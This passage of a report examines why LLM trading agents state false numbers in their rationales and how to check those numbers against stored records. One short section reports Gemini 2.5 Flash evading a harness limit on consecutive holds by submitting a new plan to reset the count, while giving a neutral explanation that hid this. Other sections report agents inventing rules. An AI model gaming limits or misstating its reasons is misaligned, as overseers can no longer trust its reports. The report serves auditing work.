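The models in Alpha Arena had no calculator or other tools, so they had to work out in text any figure that the prompt did not supply. During development, a small Qwen3 model bought at $4,463.70 and planned to take its profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)". A 0.5% rise would have brought the price to about $4,486, but the model's target was only 0.3% above the purchase price. Nof1 reports that the model later noticed the mismatch in its reasoning, hesitated, and held the position when it could have taken the profit.

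Indicators offer many more chances to go wrong. Take the seven-period RSI for Bitcoin on 19 October, calculated with plain averages from the prices in the prompt. The last seven price changes were +32, +55.5, +161.5, −105.5, −81.5, −19 and +80.5 dollars. The gains add up to 329.5 and the losses to 206, so:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + 329.5 / 206) = 61.5

If a model dropped the minus sign on the largest fall, the gains would total 435 and the losses 100.5, giving an extreme RSI of 81.2 instead of a moderate one. Even a correct calculation would have missed the platform's own figure of 62.558 by about a point, perhaps because the platform used a running average or a different price series.

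In the Spanish study, a model reported a weighted score of 0.71 when its own inputs gave 0.56. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also found category scores that were supposed to average two indicators but fell outside their range, which is mathematically impossible. In another case, a model had all the data it needed to calculate an RSI but never did.

Anyone can confirm that these arithmetic errors happen by redoing the sums. Neither Nof1 nor the Spanish study shows how many of the false numbers in trading rationales come from them, because neither compared the same model with and without a calculator.

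When an agent makes an arithmetic error, the log shows correct inputs and a result that does not follow from them. A misread number, by contrast, is usually in the snapshot. A small difference may not be an error, since rounding or a different version of the formula can also produce it.

### Memory that keeps old text alive

DXAP agents keep written notes between decisions. Barton and colleagues blame these notes for one agent opening 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted from the settings. A copy of the strategy presumably remained in the notes, where it looked like a current instruction.

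Old text is hard to clear out of an agent's notes. DXAP recorded 77,269 memory operations. About two thirds were compactions, in which the agent rewrites its notes to make them shorter, but 40% of compactions made the notes longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, but the correlation was weak (−0.2), and losing money may give an agent more to write about.

An agent's past decisions can also mislead it. In the tests before DX Terminal Pro's launch, some agents treated their earlier decisions as rules for later ones. Barton and colleagues then removed law-like wording from the prompt, prohibited invented thresholds and named rules, and added a statement that previous decisions "are context, not binding precedent". Invented rules became rare among decisions to sell. Because they made these changes together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from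 the statement about precedent.

Some agents also invented rules based on the time since their last trade. One gave "last trade was 6 ticks ago" as a reason to act (a tick is one five-minute cycle). The count may have been correct, but the prompt contained no six-tick rule. The final version of the prompt did include some waiting periods, such as eight ticks before buying back a token the agent had just sold, so a reviewer can't tell whether a waiting period is invented without checking the prompt for that decision.

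Starting a new conversation does not fully prevent false numbers. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk started one each month to limit carry-over, but some models still repeated an earlier final score beneath a new calculation. One model identified an error in its return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) and gave the correct figure, but kept using the wrong one. DXRG found, though it gives no figures, that supplying agents with older text retrieved by topic often increased the risk of hallucination, because the market and the owner's settings had since changed.

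A harness can preserve an outdated number even when the agent keeps no notes. In the Bitcoin trade, Claude estimated before the order filled that it was risking 997 dollars. At the actual purchase price, hitting the stop-loss would have lost 0.62 × (108,026 − 106,361) = 1,032.30 dollars before fees. The prompt still listed 997 the next day. If Claude had then written "I have 997 dollars at risk", it would have been repeating its own outdated estimate.

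An investigator can find an error of this kind by tracing the number back to where it first appears in the log. It will match an older snapshot, a deleted setting or something the agent wrote itself. A stated rule has to be compared with the version of the owner's strategy in force at the time of that decision, because the settings may have changed since.

### Soft numbers that harden into rules

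Sometimes the number is in the prompt and the agent changes its meaning. Owners on DX Terminal Pro set how actively their agent should trade on a scale from 1 to 5. In version 2.9 of the test prompt, DXRG added minimum rates of observing for each level as loose guidance on pace, but the agents treated them as targets. By version 2.12, agents at level 3 traded in 10.7% of decisions and agents at level 4 in 12.9%, but agents at level 5, the most active setting, traded in only 8.3%. Barton and colleagues replaced the percentages with comparative wording, and the levels returned to the intended order.

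Some agents also misread limits on position size. The instruction "allocate up to 33%" sets a maximum, so a position of 10% complies with it. These agents treated it as a target of equal shares and traded towards that target at every cycle. An agent that then wrote "my instructions require 33% in each token" would be stating a false number, even though 33% appeared in its instructions. Each adjustment would also cost its owner the 2.3% fee.

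The evidence for this cause is stronger than for most of the others. DXRG compared prompts on 3,000 stored scenarios with the market, account and strategy held fixed, and took 60 samples at each activity level. But the prompt went through several versions between the introduction of the minimum rates and the measurement, and Barton and colleagues don't list everything else that changed. They also measured how often agents traded but didn't count the rationales that misquoted the guidance.

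In a related test, DXRG moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Barton and colleagues say that the model, wording and market stayed the same. The prompt with the fee sentence first also introduced the minimum observing rates, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large increase. The fee was real, but an agent that cites a number prominently may do so mainly because of where the number stood in the prompt.

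Searching the prompt for a hardened number won't expose the error, because the number is there. The reviewer has to compare the words around it, since "up to", "about" or "typically" in the prompt will have become "must", "target" or "rule" in the rationale.

### Qualifiers lost in a handover

When several agents share the work, they often pass each other summaries, which can include a number but omit the words that qualify it. In an invented example, a company reports that revenue rose 12%, with 9 points of the rise coming from an acquisition. The analyst agent passes on "revenue up 12%", which is true but leaves out the acquisition. The trading agent then buys because of "12% organic growth", meaning growth without acquisitions.

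*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of shortening affects investment judgements. The study used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut each document to 4–5% of its length. Two other models then judged the company's outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish. Lee and colleagues also had these two models reread the full documents to see how often their judgements changed by chance.

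| Share of judgements that changed | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| After rereading the full document | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| After reading the summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |

The summaries of filings tended to keep the main results and drop the caveats and comparisons. This context made up 25% of the facts in the original filings but 9% in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases for filings, while adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Lost context is therefore one cause of the changed judgements, though putting it back did not reverse most of them.

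The experiment is well controlled, but it measured changes in judgement. Lee and colleagues did not count false numbers in the second model's output, so the last step of the revenue example remains an inference.

Software agents also lose information in handovers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined a system in which a coordinating agent delegated coding to others. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had a required detail but never passed it on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on a task where one agent had to pass on rules it had worked out for itself, and found some loss in all six. The information may also arrive in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a required security approval that the next agent received as "a formality" that shouldn't delay the work.

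*AppSci-Bench* sorts these failures by where they arise, and its categories would also suit trading logs. If the coordinator never had the detail, the failure is in gathering information. If it had the detail but no message to the other agent contained it, the failure is in the handover. If the other agent received the detail and still made the error, the fault lies with that agent. To apply this to a trading system, an investigator needs a copy of every message between the agents and should look for the last one in which the number still had its qualifier.

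### Reasons that follow the choice

An agent may also choose a trade for one reason and give a different one in its explanation. In DXRG's experiment with token names, the names influenced the models' choices, but the explanations cited market data.

The output format can encourage agents to state false numbers. In Claude's Bitcoin order, the fields for the action, leverage and quantity came before the justification. Language models write in sequence, so nothing Claude wrote in the justification could change those fields. Its reasons were not necessarily an afterthought, though, because it had already discussed the trade at length in its reasoning trace.

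In a test by Nof1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explanation that did not match its private reasoning. The harness allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row and prompted the model for a one-line thought with each action. The model's private reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then submitted a new trading plan, which reset the count, gave a neutral explanation for the change, and went back to holding. The test involved one model in an experimental version of the harness, and Nof1 reports no number in the misleading explanation.

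On DXAP, a number that agents had to calculate had little effect on the size of their trades. DXRG tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate, before each purchase, the liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move against them before the platform forcibly closed the position. Barton and colleagues found that agents stated this distance in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, and chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues suspect that agents mentioned the distance mainly when they already meant to trade aggressively. They don't say how many of the stated distances were correct.

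A model that has already chosen a trade and needs support for it may make up a number, just as a model with missing data might. One of the Spanish cases could be an example. A model gave a company a score of 0.72 and then could not reproduce the factors or weights behind it, but it might have calculated the score properly and lost track of the working. None of these researchers has shown a model inventing a number to defend a choice it had already made.

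Logs can provide only weak evidence of this cause. An agent may keep taking the same action but change its stated reason, citing the RSI until the RSI no longer supports the action and then citing volume. Its private reasoning may also differ from the published rationale, though the private reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted either. A stronger test is to rerun the decision with the number changed and see whether the action changes.

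### When several causes fit the same number

The funding income that DXAP agents claimed on paper accounts could have arisen in at least four ways. Barton and colleagues list it among the failures of memory, and an agent may have repeated an earlier claim, but that does not explain the first claim. The agent may have expected a payment and supplied a plausible amount. If its data included a funding rate, as the Alpha Arena prompts did, it may have mistaken the rate for a payment, or multiplied the rate by its position and recorded the result as income.

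The log could narrow down where the income figure came from. The first mention of the income is the most useful one to check, since later ones may only be copies. If the prompt for that decision contained a funding rate, and the rate multiplied by the position gives the claimed amount, the agent probably calculated a payment that the platform never made. If the prompt had no rate and no earlier text mentions the income, the model most likely invented the figure.

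## How to check a stated number against the record

Checking the numbers in a rationale takes six steps:

1. Store everything the agent saw, wrote and did in the decision.
2. Extract the numeric claims from the rationale.
3. Bind each claim to an asset, quantity, time window, moment and unit.
4. Recompute the number from the stored data.
5. Compare it with the stated number, within a tolerance fixed in advance.
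6. Label the claim true, false, without a source, or unscorable.

Software can do most of the checking for prices, indicators and account figures. A statement such as "momentum is strong" contains no number to recompute, so a human reviewer or a second model needs to check it.

### Storing the decision

The platform has to save the evidence at the time of the decision, because prices, balances and the owner's settings may have changed by the time someone questions a number.

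| Record | What to save | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Unrounded market and account data, with times and enough past prices to recompute each indicator | Prices, indicators |
| Rendered prompt | The exact text the model received, including memory and the owner's strategy | Rules, thresholds, repeated old numbers |
| Tool outputs | The full content of every reply, including errors | Figures the agent looked up |
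| Order | The order as the model wrote it, and the platform's response | What the agent tried to do |
| Fills | Price, quantity, fee and time of each | Purchase prices, fees, amounts traded |
| Ledger, before and after | Cash, positions, costs and fees | Balances, holdings, profit |
| Rationale | The full text, and whether the agent wrote it before or after the fill | None; it contains the claims |

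The rendered prompt, which is the template with the data filled in, may contain rounded numbers, as the XRP entry price in Alpha Arena probably was. A checker needs the unrounded price to calculate the correct profit and the rounded price to understand why an agent might have calculated a different figure.

Saving the ledger before and after the decision makes it possible to check the ledger against the fills. Liu and colleagues calculated the change in each position from the two snapshots, then compared it with the shares bought minus the shares sold in the fills.

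Every record should carry the same decision identifier and a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash. Tian and colleagues checked the hashes of 7,299 cryptocurrency round files and 14,834 files of model calls, and all matched. A match shows that a file hasn't changed since the platform recorded its hash, but not that the contents were right when recorded or that the platform kept every file.

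It is harder to establish that the record is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that an operator cannot prove from its own records alone that it left nothing out. This matters most for claims that seem to have no source, since the source may be a tool reply that the platform failed to save. Records kept by someone else, such as an exchange's list of fills, can reveal some omissions.

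A transcript is also a poor substitute for the underlying data. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) compared several kinds of saved evidence on 12 claims from agent evaluations. Transcripts, final scores and generic signed receipts settled none of the claims. All 12 were settled by a format designed to keep the inputs behind each claim, but removing any one of its 13 groups of fields left at least one claim unsettled. Checking an RSI requires the past prices and the formula, so a transcript that contains only "RSI 62.5" cannot confirm the number.

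### Extracting and binding the claims

A simple way to extract claims is to search for patterns of digits, currency signs and percent signs. This will miss claims written in words, such as "the position has doubled" or "half my account is in cash", so the search also needs a list of such phrases. It should exclude price targets and promises.

Binding means writing down exactly what the number refers to. With Claude's Bitcoin prompt, for example, "Bitcoin's RSI is 45" would have been true of the four-hour data and false of the three-minute data. If a rationale doesn't name the window, the checker needs a fixed rule, such as using the window in the owner's strategy. A checker who instead accepts any reading that makes the number true will count fewer errors, so anyone publishing an error rate should state which rule they used.

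*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often binding goes wrong in financial analyst agents, which do not trade. The agents answered 540 questions from 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in a filing, but it was the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

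Zhu and colleagues scored each number's value and binding separately. A number passed the value check if its digits matched the cited source, or if the agent had calculated it correctly from numbers that did. It passed the binding check if it referred to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope (one firm or the whole group, for example). They call a number that passes the value check but fails the binding check "right number, wrong account", or RNWA.

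| Agent | Scored claims | Passed value check | Passed binding check | RNWA, % of scored claims | RNWA, % of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of the failing claims were RNWA errors. A checker that tested only the digits and the arithmetic would have accepted all of these errors.

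The definition of RNWA accounts for part of this share. It includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which some people would call a wrong answer. Without those cases, RNWA errors make up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures. The definition also includes errors of scale, because the value check ignores factors of a thousand. For example, Claude wrote "$0.54 million" for an amount of $542, which passed the value check but failed binding on the unit.

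The value check also ignores plus and minus signs. Of 350 claims that passed it and included a direction of change, 20 had the wrong direction. All 20 failed the binding check, but Zhu and colleagues warn that such a claim could pass both checks. A check on trading rationales should compare signs directly, because "up 3%" and "down 3%" may support opposite trades.

These rates may not carry over to trading agents, which usually work from a short, labelled snapshot and don't have to search thousands of documents. Questions about groups of firms were by far the hardest in the test, and fewer than half of the answers to them passed the binding check. A trading agent faces a similar choice when it reports a gain, which may be for one position or the whole account.

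### Recomputing, comparing and labelling

Some numbers can be checked just by looking them up. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a locator, the address of the stored value that should support it. Software fetches the value and compares it with the claim. The software sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model and keeps rejected claims so a reviewer can see what failed.

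Other numbers need a formula, which the checker should write down before looking at any rationales. An RSI formula needs a set window and type of average, and a return formula needs a set starting value and a rule on whether to subtract fees. A checker who chooses the formula afterwards can often find one that makes a claim look true, or one that makes it look false.

The checker also needs to set the tolerance in advance. Zhu and colleagues allowed half a unit of the last digit stated, and twice that if the agent wrote "about". Under this rule, "62.5" covers values from 62.45 to 62.55. Claude's "62.5", truncated from 62.558, would fail by less than a hundredth of a point, but it would pass with a tolerance of one full unit. Either rule is defensible, but the choice could noticeably change the error rate of a model that habitually truncates numbers.

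The result of the comparison is one of four labels:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| True | The record has the value, and the claim agrees with it within the tolerance |
| False | The record has the value, and the claim disagrees |
| No source | The record is complete, nothing in it could have produced the number, and the agent presents it as fact |
| Unscorable | The record is incomplete, or the claim is too vague to bind |

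A number labeled "false" or "no source" counts as a false number. If the platform may not have saved everything the agent saw, "unscorable" is a fairer label than "no source".

A claim that can't be checked should count as neither a pass nor a failure. Tian and colleagues applied this rule to the agents' promises about cash and position sizes, which they could check only with a recent market price. They rejected prices more than 90 seconds old for cryptocurrencies and more than 120 seconds old for stocks. In the stock trial, this left 53 of 255 promises unscored. If they had checked those promises against old balances, many would have appeared to be kept.

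### Rebuilding cash and positions from fills

A ledger can settle a claim about the account only if the ledger itself is right. Tian and colleagues tested theirs by rebuilding it from the fills. They started with the cash and holdings before each round and applied two formulas:

cash after = cash before − Σ (*d* × trade value + fee)

quantity after = quantity before + Σ (*d* × quantity filled)

Here *d* is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and Σ is the sum over all fills in the round. The second formula applies to each asset separately.

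Suppose an account has 10,000 dollars and buys 100 shares at 50.00 dollars, with a fee of 0.1%. The trade value is 5,000 dollars and the fee is 5 dollars, so the account should have 10,000 − (5,000 + 5) = 4,995 dollars in cash and 100 shares. If the price then rises to 51.50, the account's value should be 4,995 + 100 × 51.50 = 10,145 dollars.

Tian and colleagues used very small tolerances for the ledger and somewhat larger ones for the agents' reports of cash and account value:

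| Figure | Rebuilt ledger against stored ledger | Agent's report against stored ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0.00001 dollars | 0.01 dollars |
| Account value | 0.00001 dollars | 0.01 dollars |
| Quantity of each asset | 0.000001 units | 0.000001 units, with the same list of assets |
| Each asset's share of the account | 0.000000001 | Not in the report |
| Orders filled in the round | Not compared | Exact whole number |

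The check also ignored leftover holdings of a billionth of a unit or less. An agent could round its cash to the nearest cent and pass, but quantities had to match much more closely. A report of 0.1235 bitcoin would fail if the ledger had 0.12345678, though few readers would call that a false number.

Cash and holdings matched the fills in every round, even though about 9% of the agents' cryptocurrency reports failed. The ledger was therefore a reliable standard for judging the reports. The platform's software wrote both the fills and the balances, so the match doesn't show that the agents understood their accounts.

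This kind of reconciliation does not check the written part of a rationale. In the example above, the agent might have written that it bought the shares because funds had put $12 million into the company and its RSI had fallen to 28. Neither number appears in the formulas, so the account would balance even if the agent had invented both. Reconciliation also does not check the written summaries in the reports, which Tian and colleagues required only to be non-empty. A summary describing a sale that never happened would have passed if the other entries were right.

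Nor does reconciliation show that the prices were current. One cryptocurrency round passed every arithmetic check with an out-of-date price.

### A rationale worked through

Suppose the agent in the example still holds its 100 shares of company A and writes, "RSI is 28 and the position is up 8%." The price is $51.50, and the snapshot contains the last fifteen hourly prices, which give fourteen changes.

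The rationale has two numeric claims. The first refers to company A's RSI over fourteen hourly changes at the time of the snapshot. The second refers to the return on the 100 shares since their purchase.

For the RSI, the gains among the fourteen changes add up to 9.0 dollars and the losses to 6.0. With simple averages:

average gain = 9.0 / 14 = 0.643

average loss = 6.0 / 14 = 0.429

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + 0.643 / 0.429) = 60

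If the harness defines the RSI with simple averages, "RSI is 28" is false. The error is large enough to mislead a reader, because an RSI of 28 counts as oversold, while the correct value of 60 is unremarkable.

Many charting programs use a different average, called Wilder's smoothing after J. Welles Wilder, who invented the RSI. It updates the previous average with each new change:

new average = (13 × previous average + latest change) / 14

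The program keeps one such average for gains and one for losses, entering zero for the gain when the price fell and zero for the loss when it rose. After fourteen updates, the average from before the window still has (13/14)^14, or 35%, of the weight. Suppose company A had been falling before the window, with an average gain of 0.20 dollars and an average loss of 0.80. If the later gains and losses were spread evenly over the fourteen hours, the smoothed average gain would be about 0.49 dollars, the smoothed average loss would be about 0.56, and the RSI would be about 46.

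An even steeper fall before the window could bring the smoothed RSI down to 28. The losses would have to average about 2.2 dollars an hour with no gains, which is unlikely for a stock at this price but can't be ruled out from fifteen prices. If the harness uses Wilder's smoothing and saved neither its own RSI value nor a longer price history, the claim can't be scored. About 100 earlier price changes would be enough to score it, because the starting average would then have less than 0.1% of the weight. The people running the platform therefore need to choose the formula before they decide how many prices to store.

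For the return, the price alone gives:

gross return = 51.50 / 50.00 − 1 = 3.0%

With a fee of 0.1% on the purchase and another 0.1% on a sale at the current price:

net return = (51.50 × 0.999) / (50.00 × 1.001) − 1 = 2.8%

The claim of 8% is false on either basis. It is also false as a share of the whole account, since the 150-dollar gain is 1.5% of the original 10,000. If the agent had written "up 3%", both the gross and the net return would have been within the half-unit tolerance, but "up 3.0%" would have matched only the gross return.

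The check so far shows that the claims are wrong but not how the errors arose. If the snapshot lists 28 as another company's RSI, the agent probably took the number from the wrong row.

### Keeping each claim tied to its evidence

A reviewer who looks up the evidence for a number after a check may find a citation and a complete log that are both genuine but don't belong together. For example, an agent might correctly state an RSI of 60 at 10:30, and a software fault might then attach the 10:30 evidence to its 11:30 rationale.

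*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that would expose such a swap. Each receipt gives the claim's exact position in the agent's output and the exact passage in the source that should support it. It also identifies the version of the source and includes a hash of the agent's steps leading up to its answer. A final hash covers all of these, so replacing any one of them should make the check fail.

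Hu and colleagues tested the receipts by deliberately substituting claims, evidence, runs and source versions. They detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions (99.6%). When they moved a claim to the wrong place, a citation with a separate log detected 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run identifier raised this to 23%, and the full receipt raised it to 99%. The decision identifier recommended above therefore helps find records but offers little protection against swapped ones. The full check takes about half a millisecond per run.

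A claim can have a valid receipt even if the evidence doesn't support it. One of the simple support tests that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. Under that rule, a source that reads "RSI is 60" supports the claim "RSI is 28", because two of the three words match. The rule accepted all 16 misleading claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to exploit this weakness. Checking a numeric claim therefore requires comparing the numbers as well as validating the receipt.

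The receipts also depend on an honest and accurate recorder. If the platform logs a false price, the receipt will contain that false price. None of the tests involved trading, and the main one used short factual questions.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's log into a graph, so that reviewers can work backwards from a claim. The graph's links have types such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". For the claim "up 8%", a reviewer could follow a "supports" link to the calculation, then "uses" links to the fill and the current price. A missing link would show where to look for the error.

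The lowest layer of the graph holds the original records, which software copies without interpretation. A language model groups these records and draws the links, so the links can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. They demonstrate it on an analysis of air-quality data and on a programming task, but don't measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors. In a trading system, the harness could record many of these links itself, since it already tracks which fill opened which position.

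### From labelled claims to a rate

The same errors can give very different rates depending on the unit of counting. If 3% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that a rationale with six claims contains at least one is:

1 − 0.97^6 = 16.7%

An operator could therefore correctly report either that 3% of the numbers were false or that 17% of the rationales contained a false number. With twenty claims in each rationale, the second figure would rise to 46%.

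Errors in real rationales are probably not independent. For example, an agent that reads its price list backwards may get every indicator in a rationale wrong. In 100 rationales with six claims each, a 3% error rate means 18 false claims. These could all be in three rationales or spread across 18, so the share of rationales with an error could be anywhere from 3% to 18%. That share has to be counted directly.

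Excluding unscorable claims also changes the rate. If 100 of the 600 claims are unscorable, the 18 false claims are 3.6% of the rest. A useful report would give the number of claims found, scored and false, and the number of rationales with at least one false claim.

### How the check itself can fail

A checker that works from rounded, displayed numbers can mark a true claim as false. For the XRP position, it would have rejected the platform's own profit figure, which differs by 16 dollars from the profit calculated from the displayed numbers.

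Exchanges correct prices and companies restate results, so a later download may not contain what the agent saw. The checker should use the stored snapshot of the agent's data, even if that data later turned out to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues froze their documents for this reason, but still had to deal with several versions of the same document. In one case, an agent gave a limit of 100% from an old version of a Coca-Cola pension document, but the limit was 95% in the filing named in the question.

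A correct number can look false if the checker compares it with the price from a minute later or confuses local time with exchange time. An hourly indicator changes until the hour ends, so the checker needs to know whether the snapshot included the unfinished hour. Tian and colleagues found one record whose round number conflicted with its timestamp. When they sorted the records by time, the balances followed on from one another again. Their timestamps show when the platform fetched a price, which may be slightly later than when the exchange set it.

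A checker may miss a claim, or find it but be unable to score it. Zhu and colleagues' software left 36.8% of Claude's claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT-6 Astra's unscored, usually because it could not find a matching value in the source the agent cited. Because these percentages differed so much, Zhu and colleagues declined to rank the agents.

The software that checks numbers can make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were mistakes by their own scorer. Fixing these raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of claims scored by the corrected version. About 20% of the claims it had failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong. It was much less reliable when it failed claims on value, since the analyst judged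 26 of the 31 such claims in the sample to be correct.

False alarms like these are to be expected when real errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. It will flag about 20 claims, half of them correctly. An operator can find some of these faults before launch by running the checker on examples with known answers. Tian and colleagues tested their software on 36 such examples, including altered balances, wrong order counts and out-of-date prices, and it handled all of them correctly.

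## How to use human reviewers and a second model

A person or a second language model has to judge whether "volume is surging" is a fair description, whether a rationale distorts the article it cites, and whether the agent picked the one flattering figure out of ten, because recomputing the numbers can't settle these questions. Both kinds of reviewer make mistakes, so an operator needs to know how often each is wrong.

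### Writing the labelling rules

Reviewers need written rules before they start. One claim they might have to score is "volume is surging". The prompt in DX Terminal Pro included each token's trading volume over the last five minutes and the last hour. If a token traded 3 ether in the last five minutes and 24 ether in the last hour, the average for five minutes in that hour was 2 ether, so the latest volume was 50% above average. A rule might count "surging" as true at twice the average or more, false at the average or below, and unscorable in between, which would make this claim unscorable. The thresholds are arbitrary, but reviewers who use them will agree. Software can apply them too, so a claim about a vague quantity often doesn't need a human reviewer once it has a good rule.

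Distorted sources are harder to check because the reviewer has to compare meanings. Liu and colleagues told their annotators not to ignore qualifiers such as "proposed" and "expected" when reading a source. They also wrote rules against flagging too much. Annotators were not to call a citation fabricated just because the article title was wrong if the facts matched, or to assume that favourable news contradicted a sale, since the agent might have been taking profits.

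A rationale can be selective even when every number in it is true. For example, an agent may justify buying a token by saying it is "up 6% in the past hour" when the same snapshot shows it down 30% on the day. Every rationale leaves something out, so reviewers need a rule for which omissions count. Liu and colleagues' annotators decided this before they saw the agent's report, the direction of its trade or any later prices. They listed the important facts, using the same threshold for good and bad news, and did not change the list afterwards. A report passed if the agent weighed an unfavourable fact, gave another reading of it that the sources supported, or explained why it didn't change the decision. The agent did not have to share the annotators' opinion of the stock.

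Worked examples help with borderline cases. Liu and colleagues chose twelve, including a general remark about risk, labelled as not a checkable account statement, and a missing report, labelled as impossible to determine. Each label came with the original statement, the evidence used and a short reason, so someone else could check it.

### How closely the reviewers agreed

When the two annotators independently chose the same label, it became final. They settled the rest with the outside reviewers to form a consensus. Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra the same materials and the twelve examples, and compared the models' labels with the consensus.

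| Check | Two annotators, agreement | Two annotators, Cohen's kappa | GPT-6 Pro and consensus | GPT-6 Astra and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (R) | 95.78% | 0.895 | 89.02% | 86.84% |
| Important facts (K) | 97.09% | 0.945 | 98.40% | 96.07% |
| Account facts (D) | 95.71% | 0.928 | 95.13% | 89.31% |
| Fit with the previous trade (Temp) | 94.50% | 0.487 | 92.56% | 94.26% |
| Average | 95.77% | 0.814 | 93.78% | 91.62% |

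The models' figures are close to the human figure, but the annotators' column compares two people working separately, while the models' columns compare each model with the annotators' final consensus. The consensus may also be wrong, because it includes any mistake that both annotators made.

The models also had an easier task on important facts, because they received the annotators' frozen list and only had to check whether the report dealt with each item. Finding the important facts in a pile of announcements is arguably harder, and this comparison didn't test it. The models did worst on citations, where they had to judge the sources themselves.

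A model can have high overall agreement with the consensus and still miss many errors, because most trades had no account error or no account statement. A better measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real problems caught with the share of flags that are right. For gaps in account facts, GPT-6 Pro scored 0.833 and GPT-6 Astra 0.673. A reviewer that caught two thirds of the problems and was right in two thirds of its flags would score about the same as Astra.

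### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Two reviewers who labelled almost everything "coherent" without reading it would agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

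The Temp check covered 1,293 pairs of trades. The annotators, A and B, used these labels:

| Label | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 1,251 | 1,189 |
| Partially coherent | 15 | 77 |
| Unable to determine | 27 | 27 |

To get the chance agreement, multiply the two annotators' counts for each label, add up the products and divide by the square of the total:

chance agreement = (1,251 × 1,189 + 15 × 77 + 27 × 27) / 1,293² = 0.891

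The annotators actually agreed on 1,221 pairs, or 94.4%, so:

kappa = (0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) = 0.49

The results table gives 0.487 because it leaves out the three pairs used as examples. On important facts, by contrast, gaps and passes were almost evenly split, so chance agreement was only about 50%. Actual agreement was similar to that in the other comparison, but here it produced a kappa of 0.945.

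The low kappa reflects real disagreement between the annotators, not just a quirk of the formula. Of the 82 pairs that at least one annotator marked as partially coherent, both marked only 10 that way. For trades by Qwen3 235B, annotator A's labels gave a gap rate of 7.5% and B's gave 25%. Most of the disputes involved an agent that had switched from buying to selling or back. The annotators differed on how much of the switch the report had to explain, which the rule should have made clearer.

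Kappa also fails when nobody finds an error. In the later run of GPT-6 Sol, both rounds of labelling passed all 96 trades on account facts. Chance agreement was therefore 100%, so the formula divides by zero. A good agent may rarely give false numbers, so an operator should publish the full table of who gave which label alongside any summary statistic.

### A model that labelled thousands of traces

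A second model is useful mainly because people can't read millions of rationales. For DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 4,900 sampled reasoning traces by what drove the agent to trade, to observe or to choose a particular trade size. They used the labels to find out how common each failure was before launch.

They then checked the results against overall measures of behaviour, such as the trading rate, the ratio of purchases to sales and the share of money invested. They report no comparison with human labels, so the labels were not validated as Liu and colleagues' were. Overall measures can show that agents began to behave differently after a prompt change, but not whether Sonnet labelled any particular trace correctly.

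The best-known result that probably depends on these labels is the fall in invented selling rules from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell. The low final figure is some evidence that Sonnet raised few false alarms, since a labeller that wrongly flagged 10% of honest sales would be very unlikely to report 3%. It is much weaker evidence that Sonnet missed few cases. The revised prompt banned named rules such as "Rule A", and agents may have kept inventing rules in wording that was harder to recognise. If Sonnet missed half of the remaining cases, the true rate was 6%. A person could have tested this by labelling a few hundred of the same traces without seeing Sonnet's answers.

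### When the explanation misleads the reviewer

An agent writes its rationale to justify a trade, so reading it may make a reviewer less critical. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed in a simulated market. The market's software had accepted half of them and rejected the other half for breaking its rules. Four other models then judged whether each order should go through.

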